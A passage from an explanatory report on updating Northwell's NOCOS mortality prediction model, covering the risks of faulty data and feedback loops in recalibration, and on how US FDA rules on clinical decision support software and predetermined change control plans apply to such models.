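Levy and colleagues estimate that one workstation connected to the health records could monitor and update a model for a whole hospital system. Staffing is the larger burden, because someone has to maintain the data feed, the program that fills in missing values and a dashboard that reports each change. Levy and colleagues also recommend that a clinician, a developer or both review the updates periodically. Northwell's triage, ward, palliative care and planning teams all used the original NOCOS, so a change in the model would affect many decisions.

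Errors in the data can pass into the predictions. Suppose a fault stops half of all deaths from reaching the database. A death rate of 10.9% then looks like 5.5%, the ICI exceeds 0.03, and the program roughly halves every patient's predicted risk. The next check would show good calibration because it uses the same faulty records. Comparing the number of deaths with an independent count would reveal the fault. Limiting the size of each change would also help, but it would have slowed the large correction needed after the first wave.

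Successful use of a model also complicates updating. If doctors watch high-risk patients more closely and save some of them, the model appears to predict too many deaths in that group. Updating would then lower the predicted risk for similar patients, and some would no longer receive the closer care that had prevented deaths. Recording which patients staff treated differently because of the model would help an analyst spot this.

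Updating a model can also confuse staff, because two identical patients seen a week apart may get predicted risks of 20% and 12%. Both figures may be right, but doctors need to know that the difference comes from the update.

### US rules on models that change

The first legal question in the United States is whether a mortality model is a medical device at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria that software must meet to fall outside the definition:

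- It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

A model that uses vital signs and finished laboratory results from admission may well meet the first criterion, because single measurements generally do not count as a pattern. The third criterion is harder to meet, since FDA had earlier taken the position that a risk score for a specific disease does not meet it. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the new guidance does not reverse this, but it lists several risk scores for which FDA would use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the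 device rules for them. One of these scores predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test.

A COVID-19 triage score uses inputs similar to those in that example, but it informs more urgent decisions. National Law Review reports that FDA removed most of its language against software for time-critical decisions, but left a passage under which such software still fails the third criterion. The status of a triage model is therefore uncertain.

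If a model is a medical device, its manufacturer can ask FDA to approve future changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts: the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. The policy includes changes that software makes automatically, according to National Law Review. According to Healthcare Dive, manufacturers should state whether changes will be automatic or manual and whether they will be the same at every site. The labeling should tell users that the device has such a plan.

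Northwell's procedure would fit this format well. A plan could specify the 2,000-patient window, the 0.03 threshold, the wait for outcomes and the two numbers that may change. Reselecting predictors would be harder to describe in advance because nobody knows which inputs the next version will use, so the rules are another reason to prefer light updates.

Regulation is less settled for hospitals that build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has called on Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he doesn't want them regulated as commercial devices or left unregulated, and that three experts supported the plan.
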